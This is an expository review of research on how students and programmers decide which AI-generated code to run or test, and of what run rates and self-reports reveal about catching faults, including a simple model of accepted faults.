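# How students choose which AI-generated code to run, and what this shows about human checking of AI code

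## What it means to check generated code selectively

Generated code is program text that an AI model writes in response to a request. Students in introductory programming courses (called CS1 in the research literature) use it for their exercises, and professional programmers use it in their daily work. Sometimes it contains a fault, a mistake that makes the program behave differently from what the person asked for. The person who made the request usually has to find the fault before it does harm.

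Checking code takes time and attention, and people often use a model to save both, so they check some pieces of code and let others through. Pădurean, Denny and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Programming* that students in a large course at the University of Auckland ran correct generated code more often than faulty code. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of critical thinking. Whether they were right, and whether people who check only part of what a model writes catch the faults, depends on what counts as a check and what happens to the code that nobody checks.

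### From a request to a program in use

A prompt, or request to a model, can be a single sentence, such as "Write a C function that counts the negative values in an array." The model returns code within seconds, often with some explanation. The person can then run the code, test it on inputs whose answers they know, read it, edit it by hand, or ask again in different words. Usually nothing requires them to do any of this before they use or discard the code.

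The Auckland platform shows one version of this cycle. The student types a message, the model replies with code, and a "Run Code" button runs the latest block against the teacher's hidden tests, which are inputs with known correct answers. Pressing the button is optional, and a counter records how often the student does. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that also has an editor. After a failed run, the student sees the test case that failed and can either send another prompt or fix the code directly.

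Experienced programmers have more ways to check, some of which are very quick. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 people, most of them from universities, using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Programmers who already knew what the next lines should look like glanced at a suggestion for its familiar shape and accepted it with a keystroke. Those who were unsure how to proceed compared several suggestions and spent longer checking them, for instance by running them or looking up documentation.

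Barke and colleagues call all of this validation, by which they mean anything a person does to become more confident that the code matches their intent. Other researchers write "verify", "assess" or "inspect", and *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) notes that the literature uses such terms inconsistently. For counting faults, it works better to define a check more narrowly, as any act that could expose a fault. Under this definition, someone who reads only the reassuring comment above a function has not checked the function, even if the comment makes them more confident in it.

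### What running, testing and reading can expose

Trying to run a program immediately exposes any faults that stop it from running. Lepp and Kaimre (2026), in *Revisiting the Performance of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Introductory Object-Oriented Programming Assessments*, gave five chatbots six programming tests from a first-year Java course at the University of Tartu. Two of the 30 solutions did not compile, one because of misplaced quotation marks and the other because of a missing import line.

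If the program does run, the person still has to recognise whether its output is right. Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, asked 17 participants to find the most frequent two-letter sequence in a string, with ties going to whichever sequence comes first in the alphabet. Some of the AI suggestions were correct except in how they broke ties. Three participants accepted such a suggestion. One of them had not run it. The other two had run it on the string supplied with the task, which contained a tie, but did not notice that the output was the wrong one of the two tied sequences. One of these two had also relied on a comment in the code to the effect that ties were resolved alphabetically. To see the error in the output, they would have had to work out the right answer independently.

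Hidden tests remove that difficulty because they include the right answers. They also try more than one input, if the teacher has written more than one. But they can miss a bug if the inputs are poorly chosen. If no test string contains a tie, for example, the faulty code passes. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, adds a qualification that Dijkstra also accepted. If a function has only finitely many possible inputs, one can establish that it is correct by trying them all. A function of two true-or-false values has only four. Unless every possible input is tried, passing the tests shows only that the code works for the inputs tested.

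Some defects never show up in the outputs that tests examine. In the Tartu tests, ChatGPT repeatedly made methods public (open to use by other parts of a program) where the task required them to be private. The outputs could be the same either way, so finding the error requires a person to read the code or a tool to inspect its text. Security defects are more serious. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, cites a benchmark in which attacks succeeded against about half of the server programs that had passed their functional tests.

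Professional reviewers also find problems that tests miss. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, showed AI-written patches to the people who maintain the software. Its main analysis used only patches that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers reviewed 296 contributions, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they would have refused about half of those that passed. Maintainers can turn down code that works, so this does not mean that half of the patches were faulty.

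In principle, reading is the most widely applicable check, because a reader can reason about inputs nobody has tried and examine code too incomplete to run. But the reader has to simulate the program mentally, and *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) warns that generated code invites people to skim instead. Even careful reading misses a lot. Well before the current models, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Equivalence Partitioning, Branch Testing and Code Reading*, by Juristo, Vegas and colleagues, reported eight replications of an experiment in which students looked for seven faults planted in each of three C programs of roughly 150 to 210 lines. The students used three methods: choosing test inputs to represent each class of input in the specification, choosing test inputs to execute every branch at least once, and reading the code from the bottom up, summarising what each part did and comparing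 the summary with the specification.

Any of the three methods, applied perfectly, could have exposed every fault. In practice, the two kinds of testing exposed 79% and 78% on average, and reading exposed 47%. The results for reading also varied considerably from program to program. The students were trained in the methods and knew they were supposed to look for faults, so these figures probably overstate what share of faults someone would find by glancing over a chatbot's reply.

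Reading code is still useful when the code is also tested. Runeson and Andrews found that testing detected more defects, but reading more often located the underlying cause, which a programmer needs to know to fix the defect. In *What do we know about Defect Detection Methods?*, Runeson, Andersson and colleagues (2006) reviewed 12 studies and concluded that the methods might complement each other because they find different types of defect.

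### Two meanings of "selective"

Suppose a student has ten generated programs and is willing to check only six. The student might run the six that look most likely to be right, or pick the six that look most likely to be wrong and test those hardest. Both policies are selective and take some judgement about the code, but they prioritise opposite kinds of program.

A student can have good reason to run only the programs they believe are correct. If they have read a program and seen that it sorts in the wrong direction, running it would add little, because reading it already caught the error. Running is then a final check on programs that passed a first reading. But a student who finds a program plausible without having checked anything in particular will behave the same way, and the two cannot be told apart from a record of button presses.

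The other policy is to check the code that arouses suspicion. For example, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed professionals about how they review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. For non-trivial logic, 65.0% of respondents said they run or inspect the tests when AI wrote the change, against 52.1% when a human did. Similarly, 20.5% said they rewrite some of the logic themselves when AI wrote it, against 11.1% when a human did. The total number of checking strategies per respondent hardly differed, so reviewers seem to have shifted their effort towards more demanding checks without increasing it overall. These are self-reports, and they reflect suspicion of all AI-written code, whereas picking out the faulty piece among several AI-written ones is harder.

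People also skip checks for no good reason. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less often than its reliability and the consequences of its errors warrant.

### The arithmetic of accepted faults

An accepted fault is a fault in code that a person goes on to use or submit. How many of these a checking policy leaves behind depends on three quantities. Let *f* be the share of programs that are faulty, *c* the probability that the person checks a faulty program, and *d* the detection rate, which is the probability that a check on a faulty program exposes its fault. A fault comes to light with probability *cd*. Suppose the person repairs or drops every program whose fault comes to light, and uses all the others, including the ones they never checked. If each faulty program has one fault, the expected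 number of accepted faults per program is

*f*(1 − *cd*).

The total number of checks does not appear in the formula. Checks on correct programs may be reassuring, but they remove no faults. If a person picks programs to check at random, *c* is the share of all programs they check. Selective checking does better than random checking only if the person checks faulty programs at a higher rate than programs overall.

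In an invented example, a person has 100 programs, of which 20 are faulty, and makes 60 checks, each on a different program. The detection rate is 0.5. The table compares three ways of choosing which 60 programs to check.

| How the person picks the 60 | Faulty programs checked | Faults exposed | Accepted faults if unchecked code is used | Accepted faults if unchecked code is discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
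| At random | 12 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Mostly suspect programs | 18 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| Mostly programs that look right | 6 | 3 | 17 | 3 |

If the person uses unchecked code, running the programs that look suspect is the best of the three policies, choosing at random is second, and running the ones that look right is the worst. If the person instead discards unchecked code, the 14 faulty programs that the third policy left unchecked are discarded, and the only faults accepted are the three that a check missed. Accepted faults per program are now *fc*(1 − *d*), which falls as *c* falls, so the ranking of the policies reverses.

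So the same habit can be the worst policy or the best one, depending on what happens to the unchecked code. In a class where only code that passes the hidden tests earns credit, a student cannot hand in a program without running it, so the last column applies. A programmer at work may have no such requirement. Discarding code also has a drawback, because under the third policy the person throws away 26 correct programs along with the 14 faulty ones. If they still need the code, they have to ask again, and each new program could also be faulty.

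The detection rate, *d*, deserves as much attention as the choice of programs to check. With *d* at 0.5, a person who checks all 100 programs still accepts 10 faults. If *d* is 0.79, the rate Juristo and colleagues measured for the better of their two testing methods, a person who checks 60 programs at random and uses the rest unchecked accepts about 10.5 faults. That is slightly fewer than the 11 accepted by someone who selects 18 of the 20 faulty programs but checks them with *d* at 0.5. Combining methods also helps. If reading exposes 47% of faults and testing exposes 79%, a person who does both misses about 11%, assuming for convenience that the two methods miss faults independently.

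The value of *d* need not be the same for every fault. Faults that arouse suspicion are plausibly also easy to expose when someone checks, whereas a program that fails only on ties looks correct and runs correctly on most inputs. If so, a detection rate measured on the programs people chose to check will overestimate the rate for those they didn't check.

### Fault rates from older models

The value of *f* has changed a great deal since most of this research was done. The 2025 study at Auckland used GPT-4o mini, a low-cost OpenAI model released in 2024, and the participants who overlooked the tie had suggestions from Copilot and an even older OpenAI model. The models of late 2026 are much stronger. Most of the chatbot solutions in the Tartu tests earned full or nearly full marks, although four of the five chatbots were free versions. According to Kadam, the leading system had reached 97%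 on SWE-bench Verified by September 2026. The fault rates in the classroom studies are therefore a poor guide to how often a student today would meet a faulty program.

The other two quantities, *c* and *d*, describe what people do with the code, and the older studies are still informative about them. Their results do not automatically carry over to newer tools, because people adjust to the tools they have. A student has much less reason to look closely when one program in fifty is broken than when every other one is. Pădurean and colleagues (2026) worry that generated code for introductory tasks is now correct so often that students have little incentive to inspect it.

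## A course where students ran correct code more often than faulty code

The Auckland course taught introductory C to 1,031 engineering students in the second semester of 2024. Pădurean and colleagues had built the platform, Prompt Programming, to teach students how to describe a task to a model and judge the code it returns. They used it in three of the course's week-long labs, each with three problems. Around 90% of the class usually took part in a lab.

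Students saw each problem as a picture with sample inputs and the matching outputs, without a written description, and had to work out what the function should do. GPT-4o mini, the model behind the platform, received only the conversation and a standing instruction that named the programming language and said to leave out test code. Because the model didn't receive the picture, it could write correct code for the wrong task if a student misread the picture.

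| Lab | Problems | Needed for credit | Message limit per conversation | Success rate among participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Count the negative numbers in an array; add up the even ones; find the position of the last zero | All three | 5 | 96% |
| 9 | Sort part of an array; spread 1s along the rows and columns of a matrix; add binary numbers | One of three | 20 | 96% |
| 10 | Validate a password; steer a robot on a grid; check that parentheses balance | One of three | 20 | 97% |

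Each problem in Labs 7 and 9 required a single function, while each problem in Lab 10 required several. The platform counted a Lab 10 problem as solved only when all its functions worked together.

A student who reached the message limit had to reset the conversation and start over. This version of the platform had no editor, so a student looking at a reply could run the code, send another message, reset or give up. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on Labs 7 and 9, reports that students had to solve the required problems to earn the marks, which were worth about 1% of the course grade.

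The designers thought the counter beside the "Run Code" button could make students choosier about running code, but they mention no penalty for a high count.

### One student's path from prompt to run

Pădurean and colleagues reproduce one student's conversation about the password problem. The student began by asking the model to make three functions first, each of which takes a password and returns 1 or 0. One looks for an uppercase letter, one for a digit, and one for a special character from a short list. The model replied with code, which the student did not run.

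In the next message, the student asked for a fourth function, `isValidPassword`, which should call the other three and return 1 only if all of them do. The model again replied with code, which the student did not run. In a third message, the student asked for all four functions together, "so that I can run them all together". The counter was still at zero. The student then ran the combined code and solved the problem.

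The student had good reason to wait. In Lab 10 the hidden tests came in a single driver file, a program that calls every required function and compares the results with the right answers. If any function is missing, the driver does not compile and the student gets an error. The model's first two replies could not have passed, because the first lacked `isValidPassword` and the second, judging from the student's request, did not have all four functions in one block.

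But neither block was necessarily faulty, since the student asked for three functions and, as far as anyone can tell, got three that worked. If "correct" means that the code passes the hidden tests, this student produced two wrong programs and one correct one, and ran only the correct one, which counts as perfect selectivity. That took some planning and an understanding of how the button worked, but the student didn't have to find anything wrong with the code.

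### How large the difference was

Across the three labs, students ran the code after roughly 65–70% of the messages that contained any. In every lab, they were much more likely to run correct code than wrong code. Pădurean and colleagues give the separate rates for correct and wrong code only in a chart. The overall rate can't replace them because it also depends on how much of the code was correct.

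Averages in the companion paper allow a rough estimate of the share of faulty programs that students ran in Lab 7. Pădurean and colleagues report that the 887 students who solved all three problems exchanged an average of 4.96 messages and ran code 1.80 times per problem. The message count seems to include the model's replies, since its lowest value is 2, so students received an average of about 2.5 replies per problem. One run per problem had to succeed, which leaves 0.8 unsuccessful runs and about 1.5 other replies. If all of those other replies contained faulty code and nobody ran the same block twice, students ran a little over half of the faulty programs.

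Those assumptions are certainly not exactly right, since some replies may have contained no code and some students probably pressed the button twice. Still, the estimate gives a sense of scale. The abstract describes students as "highly selective", which sounds generous if they ran about half of the code that could not pass.

Lab 9 supports the same conclusion. Students who earned credit there averaged 2.77 runs per problem and solved 1.55 of the three problems. The run average apparently counts all three problems, whether or not students tried them, so students made about eight runs for one and a half solutions. Most of the programs they ran must therefore have failed, even if they ran correct code at a higher rate than faulty code. Both can be true because a harder lab produces many more faulty programs to run.

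### What the researchers concluded

The researchers infer that running code on request encourages critical evaluation. Their reasoning is roughly that when code runs automatically, a student can wait for the result without looking at the code, but a student who has to request a run must first decide whether the code is ready, which requires some idea of what it will do. If students ran programs regardless of quality, they would run correct and faulty ones equally often. They ran correct ones more often, so the researchers conclude that they were exercising judgement. The researchers state the inference more cautiously in the abstract ("suggesting") than in the results section ("demonstrates").

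The data support the claim that students ran correct code more often than faulty code, at least for the class as a whole. The claim that the button made them think more critically than they otherwise would have is causal, so testing it requires a comparison with students who did not have the button.

No comparison group took part. An obvious candidate is Promptly, an earlier tool that Paul Denny and colleagues introduced in *Prompt Problems* (2023). It also showed students a picture and asked for a prompt, but it tested the model's code automatically. If the code failed, the student edited the prompt and tried again. A study could randomly assign half a class to have the code run automatically and the other half to run it with a button.

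The run rate could not serve as the outcome of such an experiment, because with automatic running it is always 100%. Researchers would need something they could measure in both groups. For example, at the end of the lab they could show every student the same ten programs, with no tests available, and ask which ones were faulty. If the button teaches students to evaluate code, the group that had it should do better. The 2025 study does not rule out the possibility that students with automatic running read the code just as closely but had no way to show it.

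### The counter and runs outside the platform

The button also came with the counter, which may have had its own effect. A student who wants to keep the count low will run code only when fairly confident in it. That would reduce runs overall and could well reduce runs of doubtful code the most.

There is some evidence that students run code less often when doing so can count against them. *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY* describes a course where students relied on the automatic grader instead of their own tests. After the teachers began penalising submissions that made a project worse, submissions fell by 48%. A visible counter with no penalty is a much milder deterrent and may have had no effect. If it did have one, students were selective at least partly because their runs were counted, and a teacher who copied the button without the counter might not see the same selectivity.

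Students could also run code without the platform counting it. According to Pădurean and colleagues, several of those who described their strategies in Lab 9 had tested generated code in their own programming environment before submitting it. If a student ran a faulty program in their own editor, saw the wrong output and went back to the model with a correction, the platform would record a faulty program that the student never ran, as though they had spotted the fault by reading. Testing code this way is good practice, and arguably better than pressing the button, since the student has to choose the inputs and recognise the wrong answer, but it isn't selective running. Since only some students mentioned it, it probably accounts for a small part of the difference.

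### How unfinished code produces the same pattern

The password conversation suggests a larger problem, because students in Lab 10 often built their programs in steps. Pădurean and colleagues traced the order in which students got functions working. Many students asked for everything at once, but many others passed through a stage where most of the helper functions worked and the main function was still missing. A student who planned these steps knows that the code will fail the tests at that stage.

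It is easy to see how much difference this can make. Let *u* be the share of wrong programs that are wrong only because they are unfinished. Suppose students run correct programs at rate *a*, run finished but faulty programs at exactly the same rate *a*, and run unfinished programs at a lower rate *b*. These students have no ability whatever to tell a faulty program from a correct one. Their run rate for wrong programs as a whole is

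(1 − *u*)*a* + *ub*,

which is lower than their rate for correct programs by *u*(*a* − *b*).

With the invented values *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1 and *u* = 0.4, the students run 80% of correct programs and 52% of wrong ones. The students know only which functions they haven't asked for yet, but someone who saw the gap of 28 percentage points on the chart might reasonably conclude that they were evaluating the code.

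The researchers acknowledge the compile error as a limitation of the testing framework and suggest testing each function separately. They do not connect it to the result about running code, but the connection matters because the platform gave students a reason not to run one kind of wrong code.

### Why the difference also appeared in the simpler labs

Results from Labs 7 and 9 support the researchers' reading. The problems in those labs needed only one function each, so the driver file could not fail because a helper function was missing. Students still ran correct code more often than faulty code there, so unfinished multi-function programs cannot explain the difference in those labs.

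I think the reply succeeds against the compile error as a complete explanation.

 

It does not show what students in the simpler labs were noticing, and much of the wrong code there had errors that could be noticed without analyzing the program.

The function's name is the clearest case. Every function in these labs had to be called `foo`, and a function with any other name failed the tests even if it otherwise worked. Pădurean and colleagues examined about half of the first prompts that led to incorrect code. A third of these prompts left out the function's name for the problem of counting negative numbers, compared with 7% to 17% for each of the other five problems. A student who sees the reply and remembers that they forgot to mention `foo` will ask for the change before running anything.

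At the start of one conversation in the companion paper, a student asked for a function that adds up the even numbers in an array, and the model wrote one with sound logic and the name `sum_even_numbers`. The student asked the model to rename it `foo` and then, in another message, to rename the input `length` to `size`. The tests did not check the names of inputs, so the version called `foo` would presumably have passed. If so, the student left a correct program unrun to fix a name that did not matter. The student was clearly paying attention to the code or the picture, but focused on names.

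Wrong requests were even more common than missing names. In the sorting problem of Lab 9, 93% of the failed first prompts that the researchers examined did not properly explain what the function should do. In such cases the model may have done exactly what the student asked. A student who has misunderstood the picture can find the error by looking at it again, but not by reading the code closely, because the code matches the misunderstanding. A student who looks again, realises the request was wrong and sends a new one has caught a real mistake, though in their own prompt.

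The students' accounts fit this. Pădurean and colleagues sorted the strategies that 174 students reported using in Lab 9 after a first attempt failed. Students most often said they clarified their request or went back to the picture. Fewer said they traced the code or studied the failed tests. One student who read the code looked for errors "based off what the error is", which means they read it after running it. But the question was about how students refined their prompts when the output was wrong, so someone who read every program before running it might not have thought to say so.

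Students may also decide whether to run code based on a quick impression of it. In *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), several students described glancing over generated code to see whether it had the parts they expected, without following the logic closely. If the Auckland students did the same, they would have run correct code more often, because code that lacks a necessary loop is usually wrong. But a glance is unlikely to catch a loop that starts one position too late.

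Differences between students could also explain the gap, because the chart pools messages from the whole class and some students sent far more than others. In Lab 7 the average was about five messages per problem, but one student averaged 34. Suppose half the students each get a correct program on the first attempt and run it. The other half each get nine faulty programs and one correct one, and run half of them without looking. The class then runs 75% of the correct programs and 50% of the faulty ones, even though no student can tell them apart. Ruling this out would require comparing correct and faulty programs from the same student.

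### Evidence from a later version with an editor

*Interleaving Natural Language Prompting with Code Editing for Solving Programming Tasks* (Pădurean, Gotovos and colleagues, 2025), a later study on the same platform, gives a better view of what students did before their first run. It followed 355 students in an introductory Python course at Auckland. The students could edit the generated code by hand, so a student who spotted a fault by reading could fix it at once, and the log would show an edit with no run before it.

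The students' most frequent pattern was to send a message and run the code that came back. They sometimes edited code before running it, but they mostly began editing after a run had failed. In the published example, a student asked for a function to sort part of a list, and the model named it `sort_sublist`, although the task required `process_list`. The student ran it and got a name error. They corrected the name and ran the program again, but it failed for a different reason. They prompted the model again, and the next run also failed. The student then went through three rounds of editing and running before the program passed, with a line added to return the list.

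This student ran the code despite a clearly visible wrong name. The wider pattern also counts against the idea that students generally evaluate a program before they run it, though not decisively. The course used a different language, and its students could repair a program themselves, which makes a failed run more useful. Students who saw a fault might also have preferred to write a new prompt, which the order of edits and runs would not show. This study had no comparison group with automatic running either.

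### Why running code was not the same as catching faults

Even if every alternative explanation were ruled out, the difference in run rates would not show how well students catch faults. When a student ran code on this platform, hidden tests checked it for faults, and the student only had to read the result. A faulty program would fail whether or not the student doubted it.

Code that students did not run earned nothing, so they could safely run only what looked right. They could hand in a faulty program only if the tests missed the fault. The success rates of 96% and 97% therefore reflect the tests and the students' persistence at least as much as their judgement.

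Each decision also had very low stakes. Running a faulty program took one click and added one to the counter, and it showed the student which test had failed. Some students found this useful enough to paste the failed case straight into the next prompt. One explained that the model could mostly fix its own errors with ease when given the inputs, the expected outputs and the actual outputs. Students working this way have good reason to run a program they suspect is wrong, but this sensible check lowers their selectivity score.

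At best, the run rates measure how well students predicted whether a program would pass. For fault catching, the most informative cases are the finished but faulty programs that students ran because they believed the code was correct. In the lab, each of these runs wasted a few seconds. Without hidden tests, students would have accepted some of these programs. The chart does not show how many, because it does not separate runs where students were confident from runs where they had doubts.

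### Data that would tell the explanations apart

The conversations may already contain much of the necessary information. Researchers could label each wrong program according to what the student had asked for up to that point. A program without `isValidPassword` is unfinished if the student has not requested that function yet. If the student did request it and the model got it wrong, the program is faulty. A third label would cover programs that do what the student asked when the student asked for the wrong thing. Researchers could then test the critical-thinking claim by checking whether the same student runs finished, correct programs more often than finished, faulty ones.

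The message a student sends after leaving a program unrun can also help explain why they didn't run it. A student who wrote "Now write the fourth function" was working through a plan. One who wrote "This counts zero as a negative number" thought they had found a fault, and researchers can check whether it was there. In the later deployment with injected bugs, Pădurean and colleagues recorded whether students answered each faulty program with an edit, a new prompt or nothing, and they sorted a sample of the prompts by strategy. Analysing the 2024 conversations in the same way would do much to explain why students left programs unrun.

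Logs cannot show whether a student who leaves a program unrun and asks for "a clearer version" saw a fault or had only a vague feeling about it. To find out, researchers could use the platform to occasionally ask students, before they run a program or move on, whether it will pass the tests and, if not, why not. They should ask about only a random sample of programs, because students who have to answer every time will start reading more carefully, so asking would itself increase the checking that researchers want to measure.

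If the platform tested each function separately, as the researchers propose, students could run a half-built program and get a useful result. That would remove the main reason for not running it. Hiding the counter from a random half of the class would show whether it affects what students run.

The most direct approach is to give students finished programs with known faults. If a program has every function the student asked for, under the right names, a student who hesitates to run it cannot be waiting for a missing piece. Both the companion paper and the Python study end by recommending something similar, though more for teaching than for measurement.

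## How often learners ran generated code, in logs and in their own reports

On the Auckland platform, a program that a student never ran could do no harm, because only a passing run earned credit. In an earlier study, unrun code stayed in the learner's program unless the learner removed it. That study, *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Hou and colleagues, 2023), analysed logs from 33 learners aged 10 to 17, none of whom reported having programmed in a text-based language before. Over seven 90-minute training sessions, the learners worked at their own pace through 45 Python tasks in Coding Steps, an online environment with a code generator based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs.

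A learner typed a request and pressed a button, and the code appeared at the cursor, among what the learner had already written. The learner could then run the program, edit it, delete the new lines, request more code or submit. Remote instructors graded submissions and sent feedback. Each task description included a few sample inputs with their expected outputs, so a learner who ran the program could usually compare the result with an expected one.

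### The run counts

Kazemitabaar and colleagues treated each request to Codex as one use and counted 1,666. Learners tested the generated code in 1,005 uses, or 60%. The program worked in 720 of those and produced errors or behaved wrongly in the other 285. Learners did not run the code after 485 uses.

These two groups add up to 1,490 uses, which leaves 176 unaccounted for. If learners ran the code in all 176, the share they tested would rise to 71%, so the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 71%. The Auckland students' overall run rate of roughly 65–70% is within this range, but that is probably a coincidence because the two settings were so different.

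The counts do not show whether learners picked the right code to test, because the researchers did not report separate run rates for correct and faulty code. They found problems in 309 of the 1,666 outputs (19%). Most often, Codex had ignored part of the task or repeated code already in the editor.

Some of the 285 failed tests must have come from learners' own mistakes. In 69 uses learners put the generated code in the wrong place, and in 57 they broke correct code while editing it and could not repair it. The 285 failures therefore don't show that learners exposed nearly all the faults in those 309 outputs.

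### What learners did to check the code

The researchers describe three active ways of checking. Running the program was by far the most common. In 30 cases, learners tinkered with the code by temporarily changing a value or a condition, or removing a line, to see what it contributed. One learner had asked for the first message in a list and received a line that printed item 0. The learner changed the 0 to a 1 and ran the program again to see how the output changed. The third way was to add code solely to make the result checkable.

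One task shows why that third way matters. Learners had to write a program that generates a random number and counts its digits. The code from Codex printed the count but not the number, so a learner who ran it might see "3" with no way of knowing whether that was right. To check, the learner had to add a print statement that displayed the number.

Of the 22 learners who used Codex for this task, 11 had pasted in the task description. Only two of them added the necessary line correctly, and four others had difficulty. Another seven had written some code themselves before using Codex, and five of these added the line correctly. Writing part of the program may have made it clearer what was missing from the output, or the stronger programmers may have been the ones who started by hand, but the groups are too small to tell.

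Running the digit counter without the extra line would reveal a crash but hardly any counting errors, yet it looks like any other run in a log. A 60% run rate therefore includes some runs that had almost no chance of catching a fault.

### Where the unrun code went

Kazemitabaar and colleagues report what learners did next for 294 of the 485 unrun uses.

| Learner's next step | Uses | Share of unrun uses | Where a fault would end up |
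|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted the code | 65 | 13% | Gone |
| Went on to generate the next part | 166 | 34% | In the growing program, until a later run or submission |
| Submitted it as the final solution | 63 | 13% | With the instructor |
| Not reported | 191 | 39% | Unknown |

Only the deleted code is comparable to the code that Auckland students left unrun. Moving on to the next part and checking later can be sensible. The Auckland student who waited until all four password functions were in one block before running them did much the same. A later run of the whole program tests the earlier part too, but if it fails, the learner has more lines to search for the cause.

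Faulty code in the editor could also affect what Codex produced next, and the researchers attribute 34 poor outputs to this. One learner had written a line that joined text to a number, which Python does not allow without a conversion. The learner then described the intended message to Codex and got the same faulty line back.

Learners sometimes gave up on a program and cleared the whole editor before asking Codex again. They did this in 83 uses, 75 of which followed unsuccessful uses of Codex. Usually they were stuck with invalid code and repeated error messages, but in 12 cases they cleared correct code that they had not tested properly. Poor checking can lead people to discard good code as well as miss faults. The study gives no count of how many of the 83 cases began with code that nobody had run.

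Submitting generated code without running it carries the most obvious risk. Learners did this in 63 of 1,666 uses, or just under 4%. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (Geng, Shah and colleagues, 2025) makes it sound more common by citing the study as showing that 13% submitted generated code without executing it. The 13% is a share of only the uses in which learners didn't run the code. If problems were as frequent in the 63 submissions as in Codex's output overall, about 12 of them had something wrong.

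Learners nearly always ran the generated code, even when they left all the programming to Codex. On 400 tasks they pasted in the task description and submitted the code without writing any themselves, and they skipped testing on only 17 of them. The researchers count this approach as a sign of over-reliance, which is fair if the aim is to learn Python. But it worked well for avoiding faulty submissions, since tasks that learners solved with a single prompt averaged 96% for correctness, against 63% for tasks they coded by hand. The high score is weak evidence of careful checking, because the exercises were short and Codex was good at them.

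Learners sometimes submitted useless code even after running it. In 72 cases Codex produced incorrect code that the learner should have deleted, and learners kept it in 27 of them (38%). One learner received only comments from Codex, ran them, saw no output and submitted them anyway. Another had six lines of code with a logical error and pasted the task description into Codex, which produced code with the same error. This learner replaced the old code with the new code and submitted it without running it. Only the second learner's submission would appear in a log as untested.

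In Coding Steps, an instructor graded every submission, so a fault in submitted code still had a good chance of being found. In *Student-AI Interaction* (Amoozadeh, Nam and colleagues, 2024), students had to decide for themselves when they were finished. Fifteen students from an introductory course each worked on three Python tasks, using an editor plug-in connected to GPT-3.5. Of the 29 solutions they finished with its help, 10 were wrong. After 18 of their 60 prompts, the students accepted the whole response without any visible sign of evaluating it.

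Two of these students worked in almost the same way on tasks covering the same topics. Each pasted in the full description of all three tasks, sent one prompt per task and did not revisit any step. One got all three right and the other got all three wrong. Their way of working could not separate good code from bad, so their results depended on what the model returned and what they happened to do with it.

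### What students say about their own checking

Students' own reports of their habits are much more reassuring. Nizamani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields*, surveyed 211 students at Virginia Tech after each of seven assignments in one course. Students who had used a model said they did not verify its output in only about 3% of their reports. The course had taught students to assess the reliability of generated answers, so they knew what a conscientious student would say, and they may well have checked more than most students do.

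The survey offered three ways of verifying (manual reasoning, testing and web search), and students could choose more than one. The share of students who chose manual reasoning ranged from 71% to 82% across assignments. Testing ranged from 88% for an algorithms assignment to 28% for a report on usability, where there was little to run. The algorithms assignment required students to write unit tests, which are small programs that check one part of a larger one, and this requirement may explain some of the 88%.

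The same answers are less reassuring about whether students ran the code. In 18.8% of reports, students ticked only manual reasoning, and in another 3.1% they reported no verification, so at least 22% of reports included no testing. The true figure is higher because some students only searched the web or combined a web search with reasoning.

"Manual reasoning" could mean tracing a loop line by line or just deciding that the code "looked right", as some students did in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*. Most of the students interviewed also ran their code and compared the result with known values or with their intuition, and some were satisfied with that. One student could not see how ChatGPT's version differed from his own failed attempt, but he accepted it because it worked. Another had a model translate a C++ program into Python and followed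 most of the result, but he did not understand the part that used Fourier analysis and trusted the model there. Both could truthfully have said on a survey that they verified their code.

Small changes in the wording of survey questions can also make students look careless. Menon (2025), in *Quantifying shortfalls in students' AI-supported programming practices*, asked 50 undergraduates in Pennsylvania how often they followed recommended practices. The share who gave an answer below "Always" was 72% for running AI-generated code to see if it works, but only 36% for checking that the solution meets all the requirements.

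The first figure is less alarming than it sounds because the scale defined "Always" as seven or more times per assignment and "Rarely" as once or twice. A student who asked for code twice and ran it both times would have to answer "Rarely". Menon also found that students who often used AI for programs longer than 50 lines answered closer to "Always" on running code, and took this as a sign that complex work encourages better habits. That may be true, but there were only nine of these students, and they probably also had more generated code to run.

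Working in a team seems to reduce testing, at least by students' own account. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (Nizamani, Nizamani and colleagues, 2026) followed 96 students through three individual assignments and three stages of a team project in a data analytics course. Among those who used a model, reported testing fell from 59.5% in individual work to 20.5% in teams, and the share who reported no verification rose from 3.7% to 8.1%.

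The size of the drop is uncertain. The first team task involved choosing a topic and finding data, with no programming, so there was little to test. Elsewhere in the paper, the figure for testing in individual work is 33.2% or 54.6%, depending on which responses the researchers included and how they pooled them. But testing also stayed below the level of individual work in the later team tasks, which did involve programming.

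The researchers suggest that each team member may assume someone else will catch the errors. Sometimes that assumption is correct. If one of four teammates runs the code, the other three can truthfully report that they didn't test it, even though it was checked as much as it would have been by a student working alone. But if all four make the assumption, nobody tests the code. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to record what happened to the code as well as what each student did.

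### Why "I verified it" and a logged run can disagree

A log and a survey often count different units. In Coding Steps the unit was a single request for code, whereas the Virginia Tech students answered once per assignment. Suppose a student makes four requests and runs each result with a probability of 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that the student runs at least one of them is

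1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97.

So a student who leaves 40% of generated code unrun can still report some testing on 97% of assignments. A 60% run rate and a 97% verification rate are therefore compatible, and neither group has to be exaggerating. The students in the two studies may still have behaved differently, since they differed in age, training and the models they used.

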